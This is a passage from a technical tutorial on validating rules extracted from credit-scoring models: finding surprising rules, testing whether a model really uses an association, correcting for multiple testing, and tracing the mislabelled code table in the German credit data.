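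A threshold of 50% works badly when most outcomes are the same. Suppose the belief is "owns a house or land, therefore good". With the corrected labels, 56.5% of owners in the German data had good loans, so the opposite rule, "owner, therefore bad", has a precision of only 43.5%. It fails the third condition and doesn't count as a surprise, even though owners did much worse than the other borrowers, of whom only 27.5% had bad loans. Expectations about credit are usually comparative (owners are *safer than* other people), so the sensible test is whether the group's rate differs from the rate for everyone else in the expected direction.

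### Searching from the beliefs

An analyst can apply the definition to a finished list of rules or use it to direct the search, as Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin's program ZoomUR does. ZoomUR starts with the conditions of a belief and adds others until the opposite outcome reaches the required precision. It then drops the belief's own conditions to see whether a more general rule holds. Starting from "professionals shop more at weekends", it found "professionals in December shop more on weekdays" and then "shoppers in December shop more on weekdays". The general rule shows that the December pattern is not limited to professionals.

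The data covered 87,437 purchases of carbonated drinks, with 36 pieces of information about each. ZoomUR produced about 600 unexpected rules from 15 beliefs. Apriori, a standard program that lists every rule above set thresholds, produced more than 40,000 rules. Its strongest included rules such as "January, therefore no display in the lobby", with a precision of almost 100%. These turned out to be a data artefact, because no purchase in the file had a lobby display, which made the base rate 100%.

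Six hundred rules are still too many for one expert to examine closely, and they contradict only beliefs that somebody thought to write down. Some of the rules will remain unexplained. In a second test, on the visitor logs of a university website, the program found that the previous year's call for papers for a journal had far more visits than usual between September 10 and October 29. The journal's editor could not explain the interest, and the file was removed from the site.

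### Scoring rules by how much they differ from the rest

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RuleExplorer*, present a tool that needs no written expectations. It looks for rules that are out of line with the other rules of the same model, in three steps:

1. It turns each rule into a list of numbers. A condition on categories becomes the share of cases in each permitted category, with zeros for the others. In the German data, "no checking account" would become [0, 0, 0, 0.394]. A condition on a number becomes the lower and upper ends of its range, measured by position in the distribution, so "among the shortest half of loans" would be [0, 0.5].
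2. It fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for estimating probabilities, to all the rules. The regression predicts a rule's outcome from its conditions.
3. For each rule, it takes the probability *p* that the regression assigns to the rule's own outcome. The anomaly score is 1 − *p*.

Suppose most rules about unemployed people with low incomes predict rejection, and the regression gives approval a probability of 0.1. A rule that predicts approval for such people then scores 0.9.

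RuleExplorer displays 80 rules at a time, chosen to reproduce the model's predictions closely while favouring high anomaly scores. Users can also view the neighbours of any rule. For a forest trained for credit card approval, 80 rules gave the same prediction as the full forest in 95.4% of test cases.

The score measures how far a rule departs from the model's other rules, not from what an expert believes. If a model has hundreds of rules that favour people without a checking account, each will probably score low because they agree with one another, so the tool could easily miss the best-known surprise in the German data. The tool could also flag a rule that an expert would expect. A plain logistic regression gives each condition a fixed weight, so a rule about a combination that really does reverse the usual pattern may look anomalous.

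### What common and rare rules revealed

Li and colleagues tried the tool with a bank account manager who had two years' experience and a data scientist who develops credit card models. They used an Australian data set of 690 applicants, 307 of them approved and 383 rejected, and a random forest with 7,085 rules. The data set records whether each applicant got a card but not whether they repaid, so a "label error" in this study is a past decision that the manager considered wrong.

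The manager first sorted the rules by coverage, and most of the common ones seemed reasonable. One had much lower precision on the recorded outcomes than other rules of similar coverage. This rule covered some approved applicants who had no job, no income, no credit score and a previous default, although most applicants like them had been turned down. The manager changed the labels for these approved cases to "rejected", and the data scientist retrained the model.

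They then sorted the rules by anomaly score. The top rule approved young, single, unemployed people with modest incomes. It covered one applicant, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience, a combination that comes close to contradicting a hard belief. The second rule approved people with some debt, a low credit score and a driver's licence. Most of the people it covered also had a reasonable income and no previous default, and 98.26% of all applicants with both had been approved. The manager concluded that the licence and the debt were incidental.

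The manager attributed 16 of the 20 most anomalous rules to spurious associations and two to label errors. The other two have no stated cause. The pair corrected the two labels and added artificial training cases to weaken the spurious associations. The table lists these repairs with those from a second study, in which a junior trader examined a model that predicts whether a share price will rise, fall or stay stable over the next seven days.

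| Rules examined | Fault | Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: one common rule with low precision | Inconsistent approval decisions | New labels | 83.60% → 86.20% |
| Credit: the 20 most anomalous rules | Two label errors, 16 spurious associations | New labels, extra training cases | 86.20% → 88.60% |
| Shares: one exception among otherwise consistent rules | Bank shares happened to rise in the training period | Industry removed | 56.26% → 56.52% |
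| Shares: many rules linking volatility to rising prices | Volatility doesn't indicate direction | New price indicators | 56.52% → 58.35% |
| Shares: rules with the same outcome at high and low trading volumes | Redundant inputs | Nine inputs removed | 58.35% → 59.20% |

The credit figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A quarter of the 690 applicants is only about 172, so roughly two thirds of the 500 test cases were synthetic. The data scientist generated these from the distribution of the real cases and labelled them together with the manager, whose opinions had also determined the corrections to the training data. Retraining on those corrections would make the model agree more with the manager's test labels even if the manager were wrong. The gains are also small, at 13 and then 12 more correct predictions out of 500.

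There was no comparison group either. A better test of whether the anomaly score finds faults would have the manager also examine 20 ordinary rules, without knowing which rules were which. Ordinary rules might have had nearly as many spurious associations as the 16 out of 20 found here, because irrelevant conditions are common in the rules of a large forest.

One common rule exposed a group of inconsistent decisions, and correcting them improved accuracy about as much as all the work on the 20 rare rules. The rule stood out because its precision was low for its coverage, which an analyst can find without an anomaly score. The rare rules exposed individual bad records and coincidences among small groups. An analyst with limited time should start with the common rules, but searching only those would have missed the case of the 18-year-old.

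The share study is a better test because it used real test data from a later period (May to August 2023) than its training data (April 2020 to April 2023). In a model with 81,000 rules, the trader noticed one that predicted a rise where similar rules predicted stability. The rule differed because it included the condition "industry = Bank", and the banks it covered had been growing during the training period. The association held in those years but not afterwards. Removing the industry input raised accuracy on bank shares from 48.90% to 51.22%, but made little difference overall.

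An anomaly score can't find a problem like the one in the volatility rules, because those rules agreed with one another. They consistently predicted a rise when volatility over the previous 60 days was high. The trader objected, from knowledge of the market, that a volatile price can just as well fall. This objection led to a larger improvement than the bank rule did. However, the trader judged every repair on the same four-month test period, so some of the later gains may be due to choosing changes that suited those months.

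### Comparing rules with feature attributions

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays rule counts beside the results of three attribution methods (TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME), so that an expert can see where the explanations conflict. One of the paper's two case studies uses the German credit data and a random forest of 200 trees, which classified 75.67% of 300 test cases correctly.

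The display divides each input's values into ranges or categories, with one cell for each. A cell's colour shows the average attribution among test cases with those values, red if they push the prediction towards the chosen class and blue if they push it away. The size of the square on top shows how many of the forest's rules for that class use those values. A large square on a pale cell, for example, means that many rules use the values but they hardly move the prediction on average.

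A feature can appear in many rules that together cover few cases. For example, a decision tree might first split 1,000 applicants by savings and classify the 900 with large savings as "good". It might then split the other 100 by whether they have a telephone, with further splits dividing them among eight end points. All eight resulting rules would include the telephone but together cover only 10% of applicants, while the single rule for large savings would cover 90%. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues saw something similar in their other case study, on weather data, where one measure of height appeared in many rules for all three classes but had little effect on the attributions.

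This limits what a conflict between rule counts and attributions can show. For the input "other installment plans", the rule counts indicate the opposite direction of effect from all three attribution methods. The conflict may come from an interaction between inputs, or from many rules that few applicants reach. Measuring how many applicants those rules cover would help distinguish these explanations.

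Agreement is also easy to misread, because all the methods describe the same model and can all correctly identify something false that it has learned. For example, they broadly agreed about "no checking account", although the label was wrong. Two of the three methods, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, are not independent, since both estimate the Shapley value. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't make a model correct, fair or causally valid. It does provide some assurance that a pattern belongs to the model and is not a quirk of one explanation method.

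XALIGN has no place to enter expectations, so experts compare the display with the expectations they remember. They also judge agreement by eye, and the final step of the proposed procedure, in which they repair the data or the model, remains future work. A written list of expectations would be easy to add. The analyst could mark each cell whose colour contradicts the expected direction, then look first at the marked cells with the most applicants.

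### How large a contradiction has to be

Some rules contradict expectations by too little to matter. In *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 100,000 records from Lending Club, a US lending platform. The network converts into weighted rules. They read a weight above 0.5 as counting against the applicant and a weight below 0.5 as counting in the applicant's favour. They report that some rules "defy common sense", such as the one for applicants whose information nobody had verified. Its weight is 0.49, which is only just on the favourable side.

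Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to check the data, but 0.49 is almost neutral. The weight for a credit grade of A, which they present as an ordinary favourable factor, is 0.45, five times as far from neutral. The expectation may also be wrong, since a lender might choose to verify the applicants it doubts. If the experts had written down how large a difference would surprise them, this rule would probably not have qualified as a contradiction.

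The grade A rule may deserve more attention, although it looks unsurprising. The model combines three groups of rules, with weights of 6.92 for loan information, −0.70 for credit history and 1.04 for personal details such as income. Grade A belongs to the credit history group. If the model simply adds the weighted group scores, that group's negative weight means that anything lowering its score raises the predicted risk, and a grade of A would count slightly against the applicant.

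### Measuring agreement across a whole model

Checking rules one at a time doesn't show how well the whole model fits what experts know. In *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues propose judging models on accuracy, ease of understanding, and "justifiability", meaning agreement with domain knowledge. They introduce a metric for justifiability and apply it to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company.

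A crude measure of agreement with experts is the share of applicants whose category follows the written expectation. For account status in the German data, it is 60.6%, because the 394 loans labelled "no checking account" break the expected order. A lender could use this figure to compare two models of similar accuracy, but the experts or the labels may be wrong. Here the low figure would make the model look bad when the error was in the data file. If the experts expected locals to be safer, the swapped labels for foreign workers would even improve the score.

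Some lenders make a model match expert expectations by adding a monotonicity constraint, which allows a prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, a constraint can ensure that higher income never increases the predicted risk. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares constrained and unconstrained models on five public credit data sets to measure how much the constraint reduces performance. Constraints can stop a model from using a pattern that makes no sense, but they also hide the pattern from anyone who reads the model's rules. If a constraint had required property ownership to reduce the predicted risk in the corrected German data, the rules would not have shown that owners repaid worse. An analyst who wants to find unexpected associations should therefore extract rules from an unconstrained model first, and add constraints only after investigating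 those rules.

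## How to check that the model relies on the association

A rule can match a model's predictions closely even if the model never uses the input that the rule names. This happens when two inputs are correlated in the data, so that a summary can use either one. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which two inputs are perfectly correlated and the model uses only the second. An explanation that mentions only the first input then has a fidelity of 100%, even though it names the wrong input.

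In a constructed example with a slightly looser link, a bank has 1,000 borrowers. Its model predicts "good" for everyone aged 60 or over and "bad" for everyone else. Most of the older borrowers gave no email address.

| Invented borrowers | Number | Predicted good | Recorded good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email address, 60 or over | 390 | 390 | 351 |
| No email address, under 60 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Email address, 60 or over | 20 | 20 | 18 |
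| Email address, under 60 | 580 | 0 | 174 |

A surrogate of this model might contain the rule "no email address, therefore good". The rule covers 40% of borrowers. Its precision is 97.5% on the model's predictions, against a base rate of 41%, and 88.5% on the recorded outcomes, against a base rate of 54.6%. A lender would probably find the rule unexpected and might look for an explanation, even though the model ignores email addresses. Five checks can prevent this mistake, starting with those that take the least work.

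### Recounting on held-out cases

The first check is to measure the rule's precision and the summary's fidelity on held-out cases, which were not used to train the model or extract the rule. The rule for the Penn State tree's favourable account group passes, since its precision on the recorded outcomes was 86.2% in the training half of the German data and 87.6% in the other half (191 of 218 loans).

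The second check is to measure fidelity on just the cases the rule covers, because high overall fidelity can hide a bad rule. If a surrogate disagrees with the model on 5% of cases, all of those cases could fall under a single rule that covers 10%, and that rule would then be wrong about the model half the time. Sometimes a rule matches the model more closely than the full summary does. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a simple surrogate can imitate a model more closely if it has to cover a smaller part of the input space.

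Neither check exposes the email rule. Held-out borrowers from the same bank will show the same link between age and email addresses, so the rule will match the model as well as before, but borrowers from elsewhere may not show that link. Lakkaraju and colleagues built explanations of a neural network on one population and measured their fidelity on another. MUSE, an existing rule-set method, matched the network on 75% of defendants in one US state but only 59% in a second. Its fidelity fell from 66% to 51% for students in another school district, and from 79% to 61% for patients in another county. Their own method, ROPE, looks for rules that still match the model after small changes to the inputs. Its best version lost much less fidelity, falling from 82% to 77% for the defendants. If a rule's fidelity drops sharply at a new branch or in a new year, the rule may name a stand-in for the input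 that the model uses.

A faithful summary can also miss whatever makes the model accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that several surrogates closely imitated a neural network but predicted the outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Changing the input and nothing else

In the third check, the analyst takes the cases that the rule covers, changes the input that the rule names, leaves every other input alone and runs the model again. In the constructed example, giving each of the 400 borrowers an email address changes none of the predictions. If the analyst instead sets the age of the 390 older borrowers to 40, all 390 predictions switch from "good" to "bad".

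Comparing predicted probabilities as well as classes helps, because a change that lowers the probability of "good" from 0.95 to 0.60 shows that the model uses the input even though the predicted class stays the same. The analyst should also try the reverse change, here by deleting the email addresses of the 600 borrowers who have one, because an input may matter only for some people.

Feature attributions can replace this check only if the tool handles correlated inputs correctly. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Observational Shapley values still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index because it is correlated with the other inputs. Interventional Shapley values,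 which break the link between inputs, attributed none of it to body mass index.

They then compared the two versions on Lending Club loans. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. Resetting inputs in the interventional order reduced the predicted risk of default far more than resetting them in the observational order. The observational version can help in studying the world, but it can't show that a particular model uses an input.

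### Impossible cases

Changing one input can produce a record of a person who could not exist. If a borrower's age is changed from 65 to 40, the record may still show 45 years of work experience. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status among patients creates records of pregnant men. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations.

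They measured the effect in a simulation where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs, five of them with a weight of 1, plus a little noise. When the inputs were independent, shuffling them one at a time ranked them correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, shuffling the inputs to random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2.

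One result of the shuffling test is safe to read even so. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, discuss this measure:

> *τ*′ = ½ E[(*g*(*x*′, *z*) − *g*(*x*, *z*))²]

Here *g* is the model's prediction, *x* is the input under test, *z* is all the other inputs, and *x*′ is a value of *x* drawn at random from the whole data set. The measure is zero if and only if the model does not depend on *x*. The finding about email addresses therefore stands, even if some of the artificial borrowers are unrealistic. When predictions do change, the analyst still has to check whether they change for realistic people.

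The simplest way is to look at real cases in which the two inputs point to different predictions. The example has 30 such cases (10 younger borrowers without an email address and 20 older borrowers with one), and the model follows age in all of them. When the inputs are strongly correlated, there are few such cases and sometimes none.

Another way is to allow only plausible replacements. For numeric inputs, Borgonovo and colleagues first convert the inputs to a common bell-shaped scale, which keeps the new values within the range of the data. They then predict each input's value from the other inputs, shuffle only the differences between the predicted and actual values, and add these back to the predictions. Analysts can also change linked inputs together, such as age and years of work.

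These restrictions make the scores harder to interpret because they reduce how much the input can vary. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model, the restricted score is proportional to the part of the input's variance that the other inputs don't explain. For two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.9, that part is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the total, so the score falls to less than a fifth of its unrestricted value. An input that the model relies on heavily may therefore get a low score because it is strongly correlated with others.

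### Retraining without the input

The fourth check removes the input from the data, trains the model again and compares the accuracy. This tests whether the training method needs the input, which is a different question from whether the existing model uses it. In the constructed example, if each new model makes the best use of the remaining inputs, the results are:

| Removed before retraining | Accuracy on the recorded outcomes |
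|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Email address | 78.2% |
| Age | 76.2% |
| Both | 54.6% |

The original model relies entirely on age, but a model retrained without age scores only two points lower because it uses the email address instead. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) describes this as a general problem with methods that retrain without an input. Retraining without either input shows how much the pair matters. Hooker and Mentch know of no more reliable test for correlated inputs than removing or shuffling a pair together and then retraining.

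According to *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023), changing an input and leaving it out can give the same importance score when the inputs are independent, but the two methods measure different things when the inputs are correlated. Hooker and Mentch found such a difference in data on hourly bicycle rentals, where temperature looked important when they shuffled it in a finished model but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling.

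If changing an input has a large effect and removing it has a small one, the model uses the input but could do without it. Removing the input may not solve a problem with it, though. If the invented bank dropped age to avoid treating older and younger people differently, the new model would use email addresses and make the same prediction for 970 of the 1,000 borrowers.

Retraining also requires the training data and the original method, which an outside auditor may not have.

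### Repeating the extraction

The fifth check is to extract the rules again from resampled data. A common choice is a bootstrap sample, which has as many rows as the original data set but repeats some and leaves out others. Repeating only the extraction, with the model unchanged, shows how stable the summary is. Retraining the model each time, on a new sample or with a new random seed, shows how reliably the training method produces the association.

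Lakkaraju and colleagues tested only how stable the summary was. They explained the same models twice, once with 5,000 artificial rows and once with those rows plus a little random noise, and compared the two explanations. ROPE's pairs of explanations were 18% to 21% more alike than those from LIME, SHAP or MUSE.

Rules that cover few cases need some leniency here. The Penn State tree has a branch with 11 of its 500 training loans. A bootstrap sample of those 500 would typically contain 5 to 18 loans from that branch, counting repeats, so the rule could disappear for lack of cases even if the pattern is real. A rule that covers 394 loans should reappear nearly every time.

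When two inputs are correlated, a rule based on one can replace a rule based on the other from run to run. In the constructed example, some runs would return the email rule and others an age rule. An analyst who discarded both as unstable would miss the most important thing about the model, so it helps to note which rules replace each other.

A rule from a tabular foundation model should also still hold after the columns are shuffled a few times, because these models' predictions can depend on column order. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) shuffled the columns of 49 data sets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. For one model, TabPFNv2, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders had a median of 2.7 percentage points and reached 8 points on one data set.

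### Four criteria for a faithful surrogate

Biloš and colleagues also combine several of these checks into one standard. They wanted to know how three families of tabular foundation models turn their internal calculations into predictions. Their candidate answers are short procedures rather than if-then rules, but the criteria suit any surrogate. The last column below applies them to the surrogate "no email address, therefore good; otherwise bad".

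| Criterion | Requirement | Email surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the model's predicted probabilities | At least 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gap in accuracy between surrogate and model | At most 3 points | 2.0 points |
| Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's *κ*) | At least 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Survival under intervention | Still matches the model when only the parts it names stay intact | Fails |

Cohen's *κ* corrects for the agreement that two unrelated sets of predictions would reach by chance. The surrogate predicts "good" for 40% of borrowers and the model for 41%, so they would agree on 0.40 × 0.41 + 0.60 × 0.59 = 51.8% of cases by chance. They agree on 97%, which gives *κ* = (0.970 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) = 0.94. The correction matters most when one class dominates, as in one of the 49 data sets, where 93% of cases belong to the same class.

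The email surrogate comfortably meets the first three criteria and fails only the intervention test. If the analyst shuffles everyone's age and leaves the email addresses unchanged, the surrogate's expected agreement with the model falls to 51.8%, the chance level.

Two surrogates did well in the study. The first classifies a new case by a weighted vote over the table rows with known outcomes, using weights from one layer of the network. The second averages the network's internal representations for each class and assigns a new case to the class with the nearest average.

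| Model and task | Surrogate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, few or moderately many classes | Weighted vote | Passed all four |
| TabPFNv2, ten classes | Weighted vote | Failed on correlation; borderline on accuracy and agreement |
| TabPFNv2, numeric outcomes | Weighted vote | Passed the three that apply |
| TabICL, classes | Nearest average | Passed all four |
| TabICLv2, numeric outcomes | Linear version of nearest average | Failed on correlation and accuracy |
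| Mitra, classes | Weighted vote | Missed on accuracy (4.5 points); passed the others |

Biloš and colleagues report that the vote met the standard on 40 of the 49 data sets for TabPFNv2, and the nearest average on 43 for TabICLv2, but according to their appendix, these counts use only the correlation and accuracy criteria. Averaged over all 49 data sets, the vote is 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2 (80.4% against 85.4%), a wider gap than the one that counts against it for Mitra. The vote passes for TabPFNv2 only if the data sets with many classes are excluded.

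The evidence from the intervention is also weaker than the criterion suggests. Giving every row an equal weight in the relevant layer cut TabPFNv2's accuracy from 87% to 49%. This drop shows that the model's accuracy depends on that layer, but the paper acknowledges that other parts of the network may contribute too.

### How many rules pass by chance

A rule can describe a model correctly even if the association arose by chance in the training data. Twenty inputs with four categories each give 80 single conditions and 3,040 pairs, or 3,120 possible rules about one outcome. If none of the inputs were related to the outcome, about 156 of these rules would pass a significance test at the 5% level. Adding the 72,960 triples raises the expected number to 3,804.

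The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 3,120 rules, the *p*-value must be at most 0.05 / 3,120, or about 0.000016. This keeps the chance of even one false pass below 5%, but it also rejects many real associations.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most *k* × 0.05 / 3,120, and accepts the first *k* rules. The threshold for the 100th rule is about 0.0016. The procedure is designed to keep false associations to at most 5% of the accepted rules on average. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) note in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* that analysts often prefer this kind of control in exploratory work. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. A version without that assumption divides the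 thresholds by about 8.6 for 3,120 rules.

*Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Zhang and Wong, 2011) tested 13,064 rules on the German credit data, each covering at least 60 loans. The Bonferroni threshold was 0.00000383. The paper also shuffled the good and bad labels 1,000 times and recorded the smallest *p*-value from each shuffle. This gave a threshold nearly five times as high, because many of the rules overlap and the tests are far from independent. Rules with high precision still needed testing, since 834 of those with a precision of at least 85% on the recorded outcomes had a *p*-value above 0.0001, which fails both thresholds.

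Writing expectations down in advance helps here too, because it reduces the number of tests. In the uncorrected German file, the difference in repayment between the 37 borrowers labelled "not foreign" and the rest has a *p*-value of about 0.01. That is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0006 for testing 80 single conditions, but below the threshold of 0.017 that applies if the difference is one of three expectations a lender wrote down before seeing the data.

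The bank-account rule passes every version of the test. Among the 394 borrowers labelled as having no checking account, 88.3% had good loans, compared with 58.1% of the other 606. The difference in standard errors is:

> *z* = (0.883 − 0.581) / √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/394 + 1/606)) ≈ 10.2

The result, *z* = 10.2, is well above the value of about 4.6 that even the strict threshold for 13,064 rules requires. But the label is wrong, and no significance test could reveal this, because the calculation uses only the counts and not the category's name.

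### Equally accurate models can use different inputs

The invented bank could have ended up with a model that uses email addresses instead of age, and its accuracy would have been only two points lower. Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it relative to a reference model, *f*₀:

> *R*(*ε*) = {*f* : expected loss of *f* ≤ expected loss of *f*₀ + *ε*}

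The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and *ε* is the largest difference in loss that the analyst will ignore. If *ε* is two percentage points of error, the age model and the email model belong to the same set.

Models can differ in this way even if their inputs are unrelated. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) constructs a credit score from four independent inputs:

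> score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

Given the ranges of the inputs, inquiries move the score by an average of 37.5 points, history by 31.25, utilisation by 25 and delinquencies by 24. Several models learned to predict the score with low error, but SHAP gave the inputs different importance scores from model to model and sometimes ranked them in a different order.

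This also happens with real data. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) found every near-optimal small tree for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and inputs about prior offences were very important in some of them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review, reports that feature attributions often conflict between models in a Rashomon set.

If a bank uses one model to decide on loans, the analyst should check what that model relies on, because its applicants are affected by that model even if another would have used something else. If the question is about borrowers in general, the analyst needs to check several models. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that new random seeds and bootstrap samples can produce other models that perform about as well. An analyst could train 50 models this way, keep those within a percentage point of the best, and count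 how many change their predictions when the input changes.

Suppose all 50 models are accurate enough to keep. If 48 of them rely on the input, the association is probably a feature of the data and not an accident of training. If only five do, the bank can choose a model that doesn't use it and lose almost no accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes searches of this kind for models that discriminate less. Even if all 50 models rely on the association, it may not hold outside the data, because they were all trained on the same records. Fifty accurate models of the uncorrected German file would probably all favour people with "no checking account".

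## How to check for errors in the data: the missing bank account

The rule "no checking account, therefore good credit risk" passes every check described so far because the error is in the code table, which lists what each code in the data means. The 394 borrowers labeled "no checking account" all had accounts, and they were the customers with the highest balances or a regular salary.

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report, *South German Credit Data*, that corrected the table using a second copy of the data from the University of Munich and other German-language sources. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts the corrected data as *South German Credit* (2019), with a description that mentions "severe errors in the coding information" of the old file. Szepannek and Lübke counted 11 of the 20 inputs as needing correction. Six had labels on the wrong categories: checking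 account, credit history, savings, property, housing and foreign worker. A seventh, which combines marital status and sex, used a single code for two groups. The other four looked like ordinary numbers but were codes for ranges.

### Two readings of the account variable

The old labels for codes 1 to 4 are in SAS's *Variable Layout for SAMPSIO.DMAGECR (German Credit Data Set)*, the documentation for a sample file in a statistics package. The correct labels are in the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a supplement to a German statistics textbook. The last column below comes from Szepannek and Lübke, who trained their model on 700 of the 1,000 loans.

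| Code | Loans | Old label | Correct label | Bad loans, full file | Bad loans, training split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 | Below 0 marks | No checking account | 49.3% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 269 | 0 to under 200 marks | No balance, or overdrawn | 39.0% | 39.7% |
| 3 | 63 | 200 marks or more, or salary paid in for at least a year | 0 to under 200 marks | 22.2% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 394 | No checking account | 200 marks or more, or salary account for at least a year | 11.7% | 10.5% |

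The old table has nearly the same four labels as the correct one, but "no checking account" is at the bottom of the list instead of the top, and the others are each one place higher. The labels for savings and housing are out of order in the same way. Somebody may have tidied the lists by putting the "none" category last, without changing the codes to match.

With the correct labels, the share of bad loans falls at every step from no account to the highest balances. The rule becomes "at least 200 marks or a long-standing salary account, therefore good credit risk", which lenders would expect. Its coverage is still 39.4%, and its precision on the recorded outcomes 88.3%.

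### Clues in the old file

The account variable gave only a weak clue. Among the three groups that the old table labels as account holders, the share of bad loans fell as the balance rose, as a lender would expect. Only the group "without an account" did not fit this pattern, and an analyst could easily explain it separately, since having no account is not a balance. The group sizes were also a little odd. Under the old labels, only 63 of 606 account holders had either at least 200 marks or a regular salary in their account, compared with 394 of 726 under the correct labels.

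Credit history gave a much stronger clue:

| Code | Loans | Old label | Correct label | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | No earlier loans, or all repaid | Slow to repay in the past | 62.5% |
| 1 | 49 | All loans at this bank repaid | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | 57.1% |
| 2 | 530 | Current loans in good order | No earlier loans, or all repaid | 31.9% |
| 3 | 88 | Slow to repay in the past | Current loans in good order | 31.8% |
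| 4 | 293 | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | Earlier loans at this bank repaid | 17.1% |

Under the old labels, the borrowers with a "critical account" repaid best, and those with a spotless record repaid worst. The rule "critical account, therefore good" has a coverage of 29.3% and a precision of 82.9% on the recorded outcomes. One contradiction of this size might be a discovery about borrowers, but two in the same file make a faulty code table more likely, because one documentation error can affect several inputs.

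The clearest contradiction in the old table concerns home ownership rather than repayment. The table shows more than 700 borrowers owning their home but only 282 owning real estate, so over 400 people would have owned a home that was not real estate. With the correct labels, 108 borrowers lived in a home they owned and 154 owned a house or land, and these counts are consistent.

A search for surprising rules would not have found this, because each of the two columns looks sensible by itself. Under the old labels, 26% of home owners had bad loans, compared with 39% of tenants, and owners of real estate were the safest of the four property groups. An analyst has to compare the columns with each other, which takes a few minutes: list pairs of inputs that must agree (housing and property, age and years of work) and count the cases in which they don't.

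### Finding the right labels

These clues show that the table is wrong, but they don't identify the right labels. Choosing whichever labels put the results in the expected order is unreliable. In the German data, that would have corrected the account and credit history labels but left the property labels uncorrected, because the wrong property labels look more plausible than the right ones.

Matching counts against an independent source is safer because the result doesn't depend on how anyone expects a group to repay. The University of Hamburg table gives each category's share of the good loans and of the bad loans. For the category "200 marks or more, or salary account", these shares come to 348 good loans and 46 bad ones. The code labeled "no checking account" in the old file has exactly these counts, and no other account category has similar ones.

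Copying labels between versions by code number is less reliable. The program in Raco's slides has to swap codes 1 and 2 for two inputs, foreign worker and number of dependants, because the Munich file lists those codes in the opposite order from the published table.

The Hamburg document also explains where many of the numbers come from. They are points that experienced loan officers gave to each category, so they amount to the kind of written expectations that an earlier section recommends. Having no account earned one point and a high balance four. A history of slow repayment earned none and a good record at the bank four. The officers' ranking fits the recorded outcomes for both inputs. The old labels would mean that they gave their highest score to customers with critical accounts. (Not every input has a ranking of this kind. The codes for the purpose of the loan run from 0 to 10 in no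 obvious order.)

### "No account" means no account at this bank

The German label is "bestehendes lfd. Konto bei der Bank", which means a current account *with the bank* that made the loan. The old English table has only "status of existing checking account". The 274 borrowers who really had no account may well have banked elsewhere. The bank may have found them harder to judge, since a bank knows less about a new customer's income and spending.

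The correct rule, "no checking account, therefore bad credit risk", applies to people who did not already have an account at this bank. A lender who used the 49.3% figure to assess people with no bank account anywhere would be misapplying it, even though the labels are correct. The category at the other end also mixes different kinds of borrowers. It includes those with a long-standing salary account, even if their balance is only ten marks, so the data can't show whether the balance or the salary matters more.

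### How the error lives on

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the old file still shows the incorrect table, with no warning and no link to the corrected version. New work still uses the old file. *Representation Fidelity*, for example, chose it partly for its "clear encoding". It mentions two of the drawbacks that *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes, the age of the data and the extra bad loans, but not the incorrect code table.

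Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, who developed the XALIGN tool for comparing explanations, name four patterns as the strongest conclusions from their German credit model: "no checking account", savings below 100 marks, loan length and loan amount. "No checking account" lowers the predicted risk, as it does under the old labels. The savings group is also mislabeled, because it consists of people with no savings account or unknown savings. Elsewhere in the paper, they report without question that a "critical" credit history lowers the predicted risk and that fully repaid loans raise it.

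A lender might have objected to these patterns at once, but two visualisation experts and a meteorologist evaluated the tool. They saw the German data only while learning to use the display, and the evaluation used weather data.

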